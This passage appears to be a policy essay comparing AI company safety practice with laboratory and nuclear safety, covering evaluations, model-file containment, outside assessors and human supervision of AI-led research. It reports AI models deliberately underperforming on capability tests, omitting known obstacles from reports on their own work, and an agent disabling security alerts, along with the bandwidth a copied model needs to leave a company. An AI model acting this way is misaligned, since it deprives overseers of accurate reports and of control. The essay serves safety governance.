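AI companies have similar options. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes monitoring real work and using other AI agents to search for misbehaviour that fixed tests miss. The company found that models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use, so the scores still help it compare models. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic plans to make its tests more realistic and to rely on parallel lines of argument.

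The readiness demonstration is harder to adapt to AI. Operators in an emergency drill know that reviewers are watching, but this matters little if the reviewers want to know whether they can do the job. An AI company also needs to know whether a model will behave the same way when nobody is checking. Tests may not even reveal what the model can do, since Anthropic warns that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. A test that finds no problems should therefore never be enough on its own to justify release.

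### Files that can leave the building

Unlike stealing a container of plutonium, copying a model leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice. The company also can't recall the copies. A rival can reproduce some of a model's abilities without the file by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic tries to block.

Pathogens can multiply outside the laboratory too, so biosafety offers a better comparison than plutonium. In 2004, researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, and the resulting outbreak infected nine people and killed one researcher's mother. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a study of AI that companies use internally, reviews several dangerous industries and identifies biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides as the closest to AI, because the harm can spread quickly, widely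 and irreversibly. It recommends that companies limit access to their most capable internal models to people who need it, possibly with security clearance.

The size of a model file also makes containment easier. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up a terabyte. Copying it out over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 13 minutes, but it would take more than nine days if a company capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its models.

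Such a cap would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents could do damage over the internet without copying the model. Laboratory-style containment can protect the model file fairly well, but the company also has to control every connection through which the model can act.

### Who gets hurt

Sheri Sangji and the injured student at Texas Tech were handling the dangerous material themselves. An AI researcher who runs a badly contained test is in little immediate danger, and the victims of the July attack worked for another company. Some AI employees also own shares in their company, so they may gain from an early release.

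Personal danger does not reliably make researchers careful, though. Sangji's colleagues worked without lab coats, and the Texas Tech student took off his goggles. Laboratories also pose risks to outsiders, such as the people who live downwind of PF-4.

AI companies could use Evans and Silbey's finding that scientists follow a rule most reliably when it also protects their experiments. A training environment that rewards cheating can spoil a model as well as make it dangerous, so researchers have their own reasons to fix it. They have less reason to care about a rule that protects only people outside the company, such as a ban on contacting outside systems, so rules like that need stricter monitoring and someone to represent those people, like the community members on a biosafety committee.

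### Owners, rivals and investors

DOE owns its laboratories and can give the contract to a new operator, as it did at Los Alamos in 2006. Anthropic owns Claude and OpenAI owns its models, so no government can transfer them to another company after poor performance. Both companies also answer to investors and may lose customers to each other if they stop work.

But ownership also gives DOE an interest in its laboratories' results, whereas a government that does not own an AI company has less reason to protect the company's schedule. Such a government could be a better overseer than DOE if the law gave it the powers that DOE gets through its contracts. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary.

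Voluntary access can still be useful. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems where these are needed for an assessment. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

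The blogger Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. A DOE facility representative, by contrast, can stay without the contractor's permission. AI companies can adopt the laboratories' internal methods voluntarily, but only a law can substitute for the power DOE has as owner.

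### A young profession

Laboratories can hire specialists in radiation, fire or criticality who have recognised training and decades of accidents to learn from. Los Alamos's standard history of criticality accidents describes 60. AI companies have no equivalent profession to recruit from. Ziosi and colleagues find that relatively little of the large literature on hazard analysis and system safety has been applied to the most capable AI. A few researchers have begun adapting methods from nuclear power and aviation.

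Radiation safety was once as new as AI safety is now. Scientists on the Manhattan Project created the profession of health physics in the 1940s while their colleagues were still building the first reactors. AI companies could start the same way, by pairing safety engineers from other industries with people who understand the models.

AI labs would have to update their safety knowledge much faster than physical laboratories do. Radiation affects the body as it did in 1945, but newer models may detect that a test is artificial when earlier ones did not, as OpenAI notes. General lessons, such as finding out why something failed before restarting it, should last, but particular tests and limits may be out of date within months.

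### When an AI model leads the research

Universities make the principal investigator responsible because that person chooses the experiments and understands them. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is only a rough guide, because people supervised this work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In the same month, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was well below its human researchers in ability. Both claims can be true, because a model can lead many tasks without matching a good researcher at all of them.

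GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the OpenAI safety report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A human lead should remain responsible for every project, even when Claude designs the experiment, just as a professor can be responsible for an experiment that a student designed. The company can't discipline a model in any way that matters to the people the model harms, and holding the model responsible would let its managers escape blame.

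But the lead also needs enough time and knowledge to supervise, which Berkeley Lab already requires of its activity leads. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which people still set the direction of research, but a company of 100 does the work of 100,000. Each person would then oversee the equivalent of 1,000 workers' output, with about 29 seconds in an eight-hour day to review each worker's share.

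People could use AI to check the AI, but they would still have to know when to trust the checker. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. A supervisor who relies on such reports is in much the same position as Patrick Harran, who assumed that a colleague had trained Sangji.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues more broadly that oversight works only if overseers can evaluate what they oversee, and that more information stops helping once they can no longer judge it. He offers this as a hypothesis, based on his own ratings of six governance arrangements. Mistakes could also accumulate if models help build their successors. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that rare cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, might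 become more frequent and harder to understand.

The PI model can work only if companies limit how much AI-led work each person supervises. If nobody has time to understand a project, the company should delay it, even if an AI could finish it the same day. Companies should also require outside reviewers' approval for any project that could change the safeguards or training of the next AI model.

### What AI companies can do more easily

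In some ways, AI companies' incidents are easier to investigate than laboratories'. The official who investigated Sangji's death had to rely partly on people's memories, whereas METR could read the messages OpenAI's agents had exchanged. OpenAI can also return to a point in a recorded session and have different models continue from there. It has to simulate some software tools' responses, and a model may notice inconsistencies in the simulation, but nobody gets hurt if the experiment goes wrong.

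AI experiments are also much easier to repeat. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in its weakened sandbox, and few laboratories could repeat a dangerous reaction that often. An AI company can also stop a run at once and save the model's exact state, whereas a chemist who stops work may still have to deal with a hot flask. But the company still has to know that something is wrong and find every running copy, which OpenAI at first failed to do in July.

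Software controls can apply to everyone who uses a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. When Fable blocks a risky request, another Claude model answers instead. A university can't enforce a rule about lab coats as consistently, but a mistake in the software can also affect every user at once.

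During training, OpenAI tracks signs of misbehaviour and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This is like working up to an experiment in very small steps. But OpenAI has disclosed that an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send messages as covering them. Monitoring therefore needs to run where the agent can't switch it off.
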